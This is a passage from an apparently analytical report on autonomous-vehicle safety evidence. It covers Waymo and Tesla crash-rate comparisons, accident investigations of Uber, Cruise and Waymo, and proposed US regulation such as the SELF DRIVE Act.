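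The human crash rate used for comparison has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a company counts each of its own cars that crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Across the US in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet with the first figure overstates its crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

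Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers because, by a national estimate, they do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo must report every one it knows of. Without this adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The share of unreported crashes may differ between cities. Waymo does not adjust the rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably favours the human drivers.

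The comparison is between Waymo's cars and everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It shows what happens if Waymo's cars replace average driving, but not whether they meet the standard in the UN draft, which is to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Waymo has simulated such a driver, unimpaired and watching the road, but nobody knows how many miles real drivers spend in that state, so there is no crash rate to compare. To match Waymo's injury-crash rate, a group of human drivers would need a rate less than a fifth of the average.

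Waymo's fleet is newer than most, so safer cars are another possible explanation. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over more than 25 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest vehicles. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the gap.

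### Independent checks and criticisms

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. Its researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the written account of every driverless and supervised test crash reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors, and two of the three had to agree. Of 736 incidents from all companies, 159 met or possibly met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a driver.

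Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. That is 68% lower, with an interval from 60% to 75%, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The cars had no fatal crashes, but average drivers would have had only about one over the same distance, and would have had none a third of the time.

The IIHS study's 81% reduction is close to Waymo's 82%, but the two are based on different injury rates. Waymo's comparison uses rates about two and a half times those in the IIHS study, both for its own cars and for human drivers. The human benchmarks differ more for San Francisco, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison and 1.27 in the IIHS study. Adding unreported crashes accounts for a factor of 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards the districts where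 its cars drive most, since the IIHS team averaged over the whole urban area. The reduction for San Francisco is 90% by one method and 76% by the other. Cities can rely on the finding that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not on the second digit of the percentage.

The IIHS team wrote its own definition of a reportable crash and collected its own human data, but it took the mileage from Waymo and the crash accounts from the companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about the accounts. Jang used a language model to classify the accounts of 2,450 incidents and checked the results against the coded fields in the same reports. In 46% of the crashes where the coded fields named a police agency, the model classified the crash as not reportable from an account that never mentioned the police. The damage pattern indicated that the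 automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the accounts. People reading the same accounts could be misled in the same way.

This could mean that the IIHS team missed some Waymo crashes, but even if it missed as many as it counted, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human rate. The shares of crashes in which the automated car was the striking vehicle or the main contributor are weaker evidence because they depend more on how the company described the crashes.

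Jang's own comparison measures which types of crash are over- or under-represented among those that happened. It needs no mileage data, so it can include companies that don't publish any. In rear-end crashes above a set severity, driverless cars struck another vehicle 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal by construction. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of crashes than among human drivers. This comparison can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often, and the model classified crash types correctly only 74% of the time. But the results fit the other studies. In Waymo's own figures, injury crashes between two vehicles at intersections fell by 96% and front-to-rear ones by only 48%, perhaps because even a carefully driven car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

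The critics' strongest objection, made by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, is that a car with nobody in it lowers the injury rate whatever its software does. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars were empty. Six of those 31 crashes involved or may have involved an injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars. If crashes of empty cars had caused injuries as often as crashes of occupied ones, the 81% reduction would shrink to about 74%. Jang finds that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash causes injury. That figure is less damaging than it sounds, because it doesn't cover differences in how many crashes occur.

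An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, which is a benefit unless the empty trips add traffic. Waymo's cars have 18% of the human injury rate, so they could drive five miles for each human mile they replaced before injuries rose. Nearly half their miles in California are empty, so they drive just under two miles for each mile with a passenger, well within that margin.

Crash figures also leave out some kinds of harm. Hawkins describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and others that drove past school buses while children were getting on or off. Neither kind of event enters the crash statistics unless somebody is hit. Waymo's page has concentrated on the most severe outcomes since June 2025, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). These outcomes matter most and are the easiest to compare fairly. Figures for minor collisions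 remain in the files that researchers can download, but few residents will look there.

### Tesla's nine crashes

Tesla's robotaxis have a much shorter record. Jacobs writes in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that Tesla reported nine crashes in Austin between July and November 2025, over roughly 500,000 miles, or about one every 55,000 miles. Jacobs compares this with a human average of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or one every 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes, and concludes that the cars crash nearly ten times as often as people.

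Nine events are too few for a precise rate. The 95% interval runs from 4.1 to 17.1 events, so the long-run average could be anywhere from one crash every 29,000 miles to one every 122,000. Even the lowest rate in that range is higher than the human figure of one every 200,000 miles, which suggests that Tesla's cars do crash more. But the human figure has two faults that the interval doesn't account for.

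The figure of one crash per 500,000 miles matches the national count of crashes, but the comparison should count crashed vehicles. With that correction, one in 500,000 becomes about one in 280,000, and one in 200,000 becomes about one in 113,000, which is just inside Tesla's interval.

The other fault is that the count includes crashes of a kind human drivers often don't report to the police. Tesla's nine include a collision with an animal and one with a fixed object in a parking lot. In the IIHS study, only 22% of the earlier reports from all companies met the reasonable-person test. If the same share of Tesla's nine met it, that would be two crashes, or four per million miles, close to the 3.5 per million for human drivers on Austin's ordinary streets. But the share has probably been higher since June 2025, when the trivial reports stopped. If half of the nine met the test, Tesla's rate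 would be more than double the human one. Nine crashes are too few to show whether Tesla's cars drive as well as people do or several times worse.

A safety monitor rode in every car and could intervene, so the crashes are those the monitor failed to prevent. Without monitors, the cars would presumably have crashed more. Waymo's cars drove their miles without a monitor, so a direct comparison between the two companies is unfair to Waymo.

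For most of this period the public couldn't tell what had happened in Tesla's crashes. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three items in a report: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account. Tesla claimed it for the accounts, so a reader might learn only that a car had crashed during a "right turn". NHTSA says such claims should be narrow. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the accounts they read had something blacked out, and some were blacked out entirely.

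By May 2026 Tesla's accounts of the crashes were public. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, citing TechCrunch's reading of them, reported that remote operators had been driving in at least two of the crashes. In July 2025 one drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence after the monitor had asked for help. In January 2026 another hit a construction site barricade at about 9 mph. The July crash happened in the same period as the nine crashes. It is evidence about Tesla's remote driving, which has a video delay and a limited view, more than about the software, but for ten months nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could have known which of them was involved.

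No later figure for Tesla's crash rate is as complete, because the released accounts add crashes but not miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) noted in July that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. NHTSA could solve this by requiring companies to report monthly mileage for each city, split by whether a person was supervising, as Teoh and colleagues recommend. Until it does, the company with the best record has the most reason to publish its miles, and it is hard to know what to conclude when other companies don't.

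### New software, new cities and rare disasters

Every comparison above averages over the past. Waymo pools the crashes of all its software versions, reasoning that splitting them would leave too few in each group. Its cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 17 million a month. If it installed a new version across the fleet, it would expect about 11 injury crashes in a month at the old rate, so a version that doubled that rate would probably be detected. But the old rate of serious crashes is three in 271 million miles, and a version that doubled it would still have about a two in three chance of going a month without one. To show that the new version was as good as the old ones on serious crashes, Waymo would need about 270 million more miles without one. That would take about 16 months at the current pace, and Waymo will probably have changed the software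 again by then.

Minor crashes happen often enough to give a quicker answer, but a version that brakes more smoothly could have fewer rear-end collisions and still fail to recognise a person lying in the road. This is why Waymo says it judges each release by its safety case before deployment and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

A new city may also have too few miles to prove much. Waymo's table gives a 100% reduction in serious crashes for the Atlanta area, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Average human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none. The 100% reduction in Los Angeles is much stronger evidence because it covers 67 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, that many miles without a serious crash rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above 0.045 per million miles, which is less than a third of the human rate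 there.

Early figures can also make a system look less safe than it is. Austin was the one city where the IIHS team found Waymo no better than human drivers, with a crash rate about 4% higher. According to Collision Repair Mag, Austin contributed only about 555,000 miles, or two crashes at that rate. Waymo's later figures, from 21 million miles there, show 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The two results measure different outcomes, but the early one was mostly due to chance.

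Even a long record in one city is evidence only about similar streets and weather. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, and its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Its record is even weaker evidence about other companies' cars. William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best systems have lower collision rates than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say the same of the industry as a whole.

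Rare disasters are the hardest to rule out, because miles are the wrong unit for measuring their risk. The 3/*n* rule assumes that crashes happen independently, but a faulty map, a bad update or an attack on the control centre could affect every car at once. Three thousand cars with the same flaw do not provide three thousand separate chances to discover it, so for such events *n* has to be counted in years of operating the fleet. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Six years without a fleet-wide accident rule out only a rate above one every two years, however many miles the cars have driven. Adding more cars would make such an accident worse without providing the evidence any sooner.

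## What investigations of accidents reveal

A fleet's crash rate can show that its cars hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but not why a particular car hit a pedestrian. Investigators can often find out, because they see material that the statistics leave out. After a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus, NHTSA asked the company for video, the path the software had planned, its predictions of where other road users would go, and every relevant design change since March 2020 (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). A company that fails to answer risks civil penalties.

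Accident investigations can show how a failure happened, which decisions in the company allowed it, and whether the company was frank afterwards. A single accident can also disprove a claim in a safety case, however many safe miles the fleet has driven. For example, the claim that a safety driver will always take over when the software fails is false if one distracted driver fails to do so.

Investigations also have weaknesses. There are few of them, and the cases are not a random sample, because agencies tend to investigate events that killed someone or reached the news. Hindsight also makes it hard to judge what was foreseeable. An investigator who knows that an unclear shape on the road was a woman with a bicycle will struggle to judge how unclear it was before the crash. Investigators also start with a company that had an accident and may never look at others that took the same risks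 but did not have one.

### Uber in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a lit road away from any crosswalk. The software was driving, and an Uber operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the collision. This independent federal agency determines the probable cause of transport accidents and recommends changes, but does not assign blame. US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, which presumably makes it easier for companies to be open with it. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 mph, the car was then roughly 110 metres from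 her. Even if it had braked as gently as the shuttles, at 3 metres per second squared, it would have stopped in less than 80 metres.

Uber's self-driving car did not brake because its software never correctly identified the pedestrian or predicted her path. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software could recognise a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, so it kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along the neighbouring lane and that an unknown object would stay still. With each switch, it also treated her as a new object, without her previously recorded positions. The software needed at least two positions to predict that she would reach the car's lane, because one position does not show direction.

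Uber's software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reported. If the car was still travelling at 45 mph, it was about 24 metres from the pedestrian and could not have stopped in time, because hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have taken 29 metres. Uber's engineers had designed the software not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a collision, and to rely on the operator instead. But immediate hard braking would have cut the car's speed at impact to about 18 mph, rather than the 39 mph at which it hit her.

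Uber was therefore relying on the claim that the operator would intervene, but she was looking down at her phone until about a second before the crash. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. They described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Human supervision is a weak safeguard for good software because supervisors have less reason to watch when the software makes fewer mistakes. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

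The full account came out in November 2019, 20 months after the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of precautions against complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. The agency also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (Insurance Journal, 2019) quotes the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions". If the investigation had stopped at the probable cause, the obvious remedy would have been a more careful operator.

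After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's braking and warning systems available while its own software was driving, and it changed its organisation and procedures. The agency sent recommendations to Uber, Arizona, NHTSA and the association of state motor vehicle administrators. The agency also found that NHTSA's published guidance included no way to evaluate an automated driving system.

### Cruise in San Francisco

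On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes the findings of Exponent, a firm that analysed the crash for a review Cruise commissioned. Exponent found that the car could not have predicted the accident. Its sensors detected the first collision, and the car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her.

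Cruise explained in a blog post that the car then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her along, because the software had classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one. Pulling out of the way is sensible after another car scrapes a door, but it is safe only if nobody is under the vehicle, and the software had no reliable way to detect that. The shuttles' fallback of continuing to the next bus stop if the brakes and sensors still work has the same flaw. The operator would need a rule that a shuttle stays where it is after any contact until someone has checked around and beneath it.

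When Cruise employees met regulators, they knew that the car had dragged the woman. They played a video to explain the accident, but technical problems kept it from playing properly, according to CarExpert's *GM's driverless car division admits failings after pedestrian collision*. On 24 October, 22 days after the accident, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit, as Luu notes in a condensed version of the review.

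Cruise paid the law firm Quinn Emanuel to carry out the review. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors, went through more than 200,000 documents, and found an us-versus-them mentality, according to Rogerson (2024) in *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Welch (2024), in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, adds that the executives had taken an adversarial approach to regulators. But the lawyers found no intentional deception, as SiliconANGLE reported in *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024). The criticism is more convincing than the finding that favours Cruise, because a company that pays for a review has little reason to want criticism in it. The finding of no intentional deception mattered because the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations, as Smart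 Cities Dive reported.

Cruise published the 195-page review on 25 January 2024, but not wholly voluntarily. On 12 January a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission had ordered the company to attach it to a settlement motion due by 30 January, according to a filing by Cruise (2024). By then Cruise had paused its service across the US and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had resigned. The review's recommendations concerned crisis response, credibility with regulators and compliance.

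### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped and then drove on, though nobody was hurt. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

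*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, explains why Waymo's cars could stop for a school bus and then drive on. The cars have features that keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. These features had not caused the problem before a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a stopped car could treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way. The update therefore disproved both the claim that the cars stay stopped for school buses and the assumption that changing one function leaves the others as safe as before.

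Waymo's monitoring detected the first known incident on 22 September. In October its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in such incidents. NHTSA had opened its investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided on an urgent repair, which reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

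In a letter quoted by School Bus Fleet, the district complained of five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November, which had assured it that updates were in place. According to Waymo's own filing, installation only began that day, so the assurance was premature and some of the five violations may have involved cars still waiting for the update. On 24 November, Topka e-mailed Waymo on behalf of NHTSA to ask whether it had stopped running during school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had demanded (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

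NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes the next incident, which had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and three others then drove past the bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, the assistant replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed. The software repair could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and the error came from the remote assistant, whose job was to correct the car's mistakes.

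Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus as a Waymo car, which makes the claim plausible, but observations from one street corner aren't enough to establish a rate. Calculating a rate for Waymo also requires the number of times its cars have encountered a stopped school bus, which NHTSA requested in December 2025.

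Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, and the NTSB added the event to its inquiry (Talk 1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether Waymo's repair had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the company said it was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

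The reply deserves some weight, because Waymo's recall filing lists 12 citations related to the fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025, about one every four days. At that rate there would have been more than 30 between April and early November 2026, even excluding the summer holidays. But a citation requires somebody to notice the car and report it, so the drop could also be due to less reporting.

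### Repairs by software update

Waymo may file a recall after the repair is already done, because it owns its fleet and repairs it remotely, whereas the word "recall" suggests a car going back to a garage. It finished the school-bus repair 23 days before filing the recall. The recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, about collisions with chains and gates, covered only software older than a November 2024 release.

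This is good for safety because every car receives the repair within days, whether or not its owner responds to a letter. It also changes what the public learns from a recall. A filing describes the fault and gives the date of the update, but its evidence that the update works can be as brief as the phrase "successful validation" in the school-bus recall. A reader can't tell how many school buses the new software met in testing or how many it passed.

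Waymo's driverless cars entered closed freeway construction zones even after a recall to correct the problem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, and seven drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco on 18 May. Waymo stopped its freeway service, began returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated the software of all the affected vehicles by 29 June. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day one tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noting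 that the earlier corrections had not stopped the incursions (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026).

*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) could report both the ban and a falling crash rate because a car that speeds through a work zone without hitting anyone still adds crash-free miles to the record.

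Waymo can also restrict where and when its cars run until it has a repair. It did so on freeways and again for flooded roads. In the flooding case, NHTSA recorded that by 20 April 2026 the company had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it was still developing a permanent remedy. The Austin school district had asked for the same kind of restriction for a few hours on school days. The request was reasonable because Waymo had no evidence yet that the repair would hold and the people at risk were children.

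Companies can replace faulty software long before investigators finish studying it. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the inquiry opened, but the release with the school-bus fault was current for 11 weeks. Because no car may be running that version when the report comes out, the findings about how the company tests and approves releases are likely to stay useful longer than those about the code.

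### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl outside a school in Santa Monica, California. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. She got out of the last one, went round its front and ran across the road, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services, and the car stayed nearby until the police came.

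The shuttles' safety case contains the claim at issue here, that a vehicle slows down where people could step out at close range. With the shuttles' half-second delay and emergency braking of 5 metres per second squared, a car needs 9.6 metres to stop from 17 mph, 7.8 metres from 15 mph and 4.2 metres from 10 mph. The girl came from the car's left and had nearly crossed in front of it when it hit her, so it might have missed her if it had arrived a fraction of a second later.

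The child crossed where the limit was 25 mph, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone. The car could have left that zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph with gentle acceleration, so its speed alone doesn't prove a violation. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is asking more broadly whether the car was cautious enough for a street full of children at drop-off time. A competent and careful human, the standard in the UN draft, would often drive well below the limit there.

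Waymo notified NHTSA on the day its robotaxi struck a child near a California school and sent its formal report five days later. It also announced the collision before the agency disclosed its investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). The first official account needed correcting. NHTSA wrote that the child had run from behind a double-parked SUV, which makes the danger sound unusual. NTSB's investigators, who had video from a school camera and from the car, described an ordinary queue at a stop sign. Such queues form outside many schools every morning, and the company should have planned for them. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing, with no finding yet on the cause and no recommendation.

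### Does concealment cost more than the accident?

People often cite Cruise to show that hiding an accident costs a company more than the accident itself. Another driver caused the first collision, and yet Cruise lost its permit and its chief executive. Waymo hit a child, reported it the same day and kept operating. The cases differ in other ways too:

| Case | Harm | What the company told regulators | What followed |
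|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco | Serious injury | An incomplete account | Permit suspended after 22 days |
| Waymo, Santa Monica | Minor injury | Notice on the same day | Two investigations |
| Waymo, school buses | None | A recall filing with the cause and dates | An inquiry into whether the repair worked |
| Waymo, freeway construction | None | A recall filing that lists 13 events | A ban from California's freeways |

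Cruise's accident was far more severe than Waymo's, and after the impact its car did something that any other car in the fleet might have repeated. A regulator could have suspended Cruise's permit for that reason even if the company had given a full and prompt account. Comparing the two accidents therefore can't show how much of the penalty was for concealment. The freeway case also counts against the simple version of the view. Waymo described its failures in detail and hurt nobody, but it still lost its access because the failures recurred. That was the right outcome, because a fault remains a danger until the company repairs it, even if the company has been open about it.

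The greater difficulty is that successful concealment leaves no case to study. Suppose that admitting a fault costs an operator $20 million, while hiding it costs nothing unless regulators discover it, in which case it costs $100 million. Hiding the fault is cheaper on average if regulators discover fewer than one hidden fault in five. The known cases are those in which concealment failed, so they provide little evidence about whether it usually saves money.

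A regulator can obtain evidence that the operator doesn't control. Cameras on Austin's school buses record vehicles that pass the stop arm, a school camera filmed a queue in Santa Monica, and a widely shared video showed a police car swerving in front of a Waymo on the freeway. A shuttle operator might hold the only recording of a near miss on a quiet street at dusk. The city could install cameras at the busiest crossings and keep the footage.

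### What a handful of cases can support

In three of these cases, the software failed after it had detected the relevant person or event. Uber's car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, Cruise's car registered the collision, and in January Waymo's car had stopped for the bus. The failures came when the software predicted a path, chose a manoeuvre or asked a person for help, so testing only the detector would not have revealed them. The accidents cast doubt on two goals still marked unfinished in the shuttles' safety case: that a shuttle brakes for every pedestrian it detects, and that it slows where people could step out.

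These cases can't show how common such failures are. Three of the five concern Waymo, but Waymo also drives far more driverless miles than its competitors, and agencies and reporters watch it closely. The cases also can't prove that a poor safety culture causes accidents, because that would require comparing these companies with others that had equally weak oversight but no crash. Haddon-Cave's official review of the Nimrod fire, the closest parallel outside road transport, gives that explanation some support, though the aircraft had no AI and the review also started with a disaster and worked backwards.

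## How regulators and independent assessors check the evidence

Accident investigators see a company's evidence only after something has gone wrong, but regulators can demand it earlier. Laws differ in who examines the evidence, when they do so, and how much of it the public sees. Most follow one of these models or combine them:

| Model | Who examines the evidence | When | What the public sees |
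|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification (cars in the US) | The maker, though the regulator may check later | Mostly after sale | Recalls, crash reports, some investigation files |
| Approval (medical devices, airliners, cars in Europe) | An authority, or an assessor it appoints | Before sale | Anything from a summary to almost nothing |
| Licensing the operator (driverless cars in California) | The authority that issues the permit | Before service and throughout it | Permits, suspensions, some incident data |

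Under self-certification, the service could start once the maker of the ten shuttles declared that they comply. Under approval, an assessor would first read the argument that the shuttles can detect pedestrians from 21 metres. A licensing authority could also step in after the service started, for instance in the month when one shuttle's camera pointed too low.

### Self-certification in the United States

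American carmakers certify for themselves that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards. NHTSA buys some cars and tests them, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls. This works well for brakes, because the standard gives a stopping distance that testers can measure on a track. But the standards mainly assume a human driver, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out, and none of them specifies how well software must drive. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), NHTSA asked the public how it should define and assess that, but six years later it still has no such standard.

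The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from early 2026, would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of automated vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The text offered for the February vote, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), would bar companies from selling an automated driving system without a safety case. The case would have to describe the hardware, software and operational design domain, set out the hazard analyses, and explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, including responding to wheelchair users, school buses and emergency vehicles, obeying traffic law and stopping safely.

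The manufacturer would decide whether its own case was good enough. The evidence has to support "the conclusion of the manufacturer" that the system meets the need for safety, by acceptance criteria the manufacturer chooses. The shuttles' manufacturer could set its limit at one pedestrian collision a year instead of one every ten years, and its case would still be complete. NHTSA could treat the result as a defect, but it would have to make that argument itself.

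NHTSA would see a safety case only if it asked for one. The bill requires a case for each version of the software. The Waymo release running in the cars that drove past school buses was current for 11 weeks, a pace of nearly five versions a year. If ten companies released software at that pace and each case took one specialist a year to review, NHTSA would need nearly 50 full-time specialists to review them all. It would have to choose which cases to read, and the bill gives no guidance on how.

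The bill also makes optional the parts of a safety case most relevant to the failures described in the last section. A case "may include" procedures for checking software updates, monitoring in service and safety performance indicators. A software update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, and monitoring first detected it. Every case must cover school buses, so the violations would have contradicted a required claim, but a company could file a complete case without explaining how it would detect such violations.

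### What the data repository would collect

For automated vehicles, the bill would replace NHTSA's crash-reporting order with a national data repository. Companies would report crashes that involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a police report, a tow, or a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. They would have to report within 30 days of the crash or 10 days of learning about it, whichever is later. The current order allows five days for the most serious crashes.

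Companies would also report their mileage every quarter, which would fill the biggest gap in the present data. But the bill requires only a total for each company, including miles in paid service, and not the breakdown that Teoh and colleagues recommended. Miles with a safety monitor on board would therefore count the same as driverless ones. The reports would end after five years unless NHTSA extended them by two.

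Rules on confidential business information would limit which data the public could see. Tesla used those rules to withhold its crash accounts for months. States could see more, but they would have to keep it confidential. The repository would cover only crashes, so it would leave out Waymo's school-bus violations and its cars' entry into closed freeway lanes.

### Trucks, tests and the state of play

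For trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act, a highway funding bill, would go further. It would give the transport department two years to write a standard requiring makers to show, through a safety case, that a driverless truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Despite the title, only a House committee had passed the bill, by 62 votes to 2.

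A comparison with human drivers is stricter than criteria the maker chooses, but the maker of a new truck cannot use crash records to show that it meets this standard. Human-driven trucks are in fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so by the 3/*n* rule a maker would need more than 150 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its trucks do as well. The maker would have to rely on tests, data on less severe crashes and argument, and the department would have to decide how much of each is enough.

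The bill also sets some rules that do not depend on a safety case. A person must be on board when a truck carries hazardous materials or a vehicle carries mainly children. Time that remote staff spend monitoring a driverless truck counts towards their legal limit on driving hours. A committee that includes labour, industry, police, insurers and researchers would advise on how many trucks one remote worker may be responsible for.

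NHTSA is planning tests. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that the agency would identify and measure "behavioral competencies" so that manufacturers could know with certainty whether a vehicle complied (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). The agency had scheduled the first step, a request for public comment, for October 2026. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), which covers NHTSA's actions that autumn, lists proposals on tyres and vehicle lamps but no such request.

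Outsiders can reproduce the result of an objective test, which is harder to do with an argument, but manufacturers can also prepare for the test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut emissions during them. Researchers found the difference in 2014 when they measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. A driving system could have a milder version of this problem without anyone cheating, because engineers who know the test scenarios will tune the system to them. NHTSA would need to vary the scenarios and keep some secret.

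An earlier proposal gave outsiders a larger role. NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024), known as AV STEP, would have been open to companies that wanted exemptions from the vehicle standards. They would have needed an independent assessment of their safety case and would have sent NHTSA regular reports, much of which the agency proposed to publish, according to PolicyRisk's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*. None of the three measures now in play requires an independent assessor:

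| Measure | Evidence required | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act | Safety case for each version, given to NHTSA on request | Passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11 in February; not law |
| BUILD America 250 Act | Safety case showing that a truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one | Passed a House committee 62 to 2 in May; no vote in the full House |
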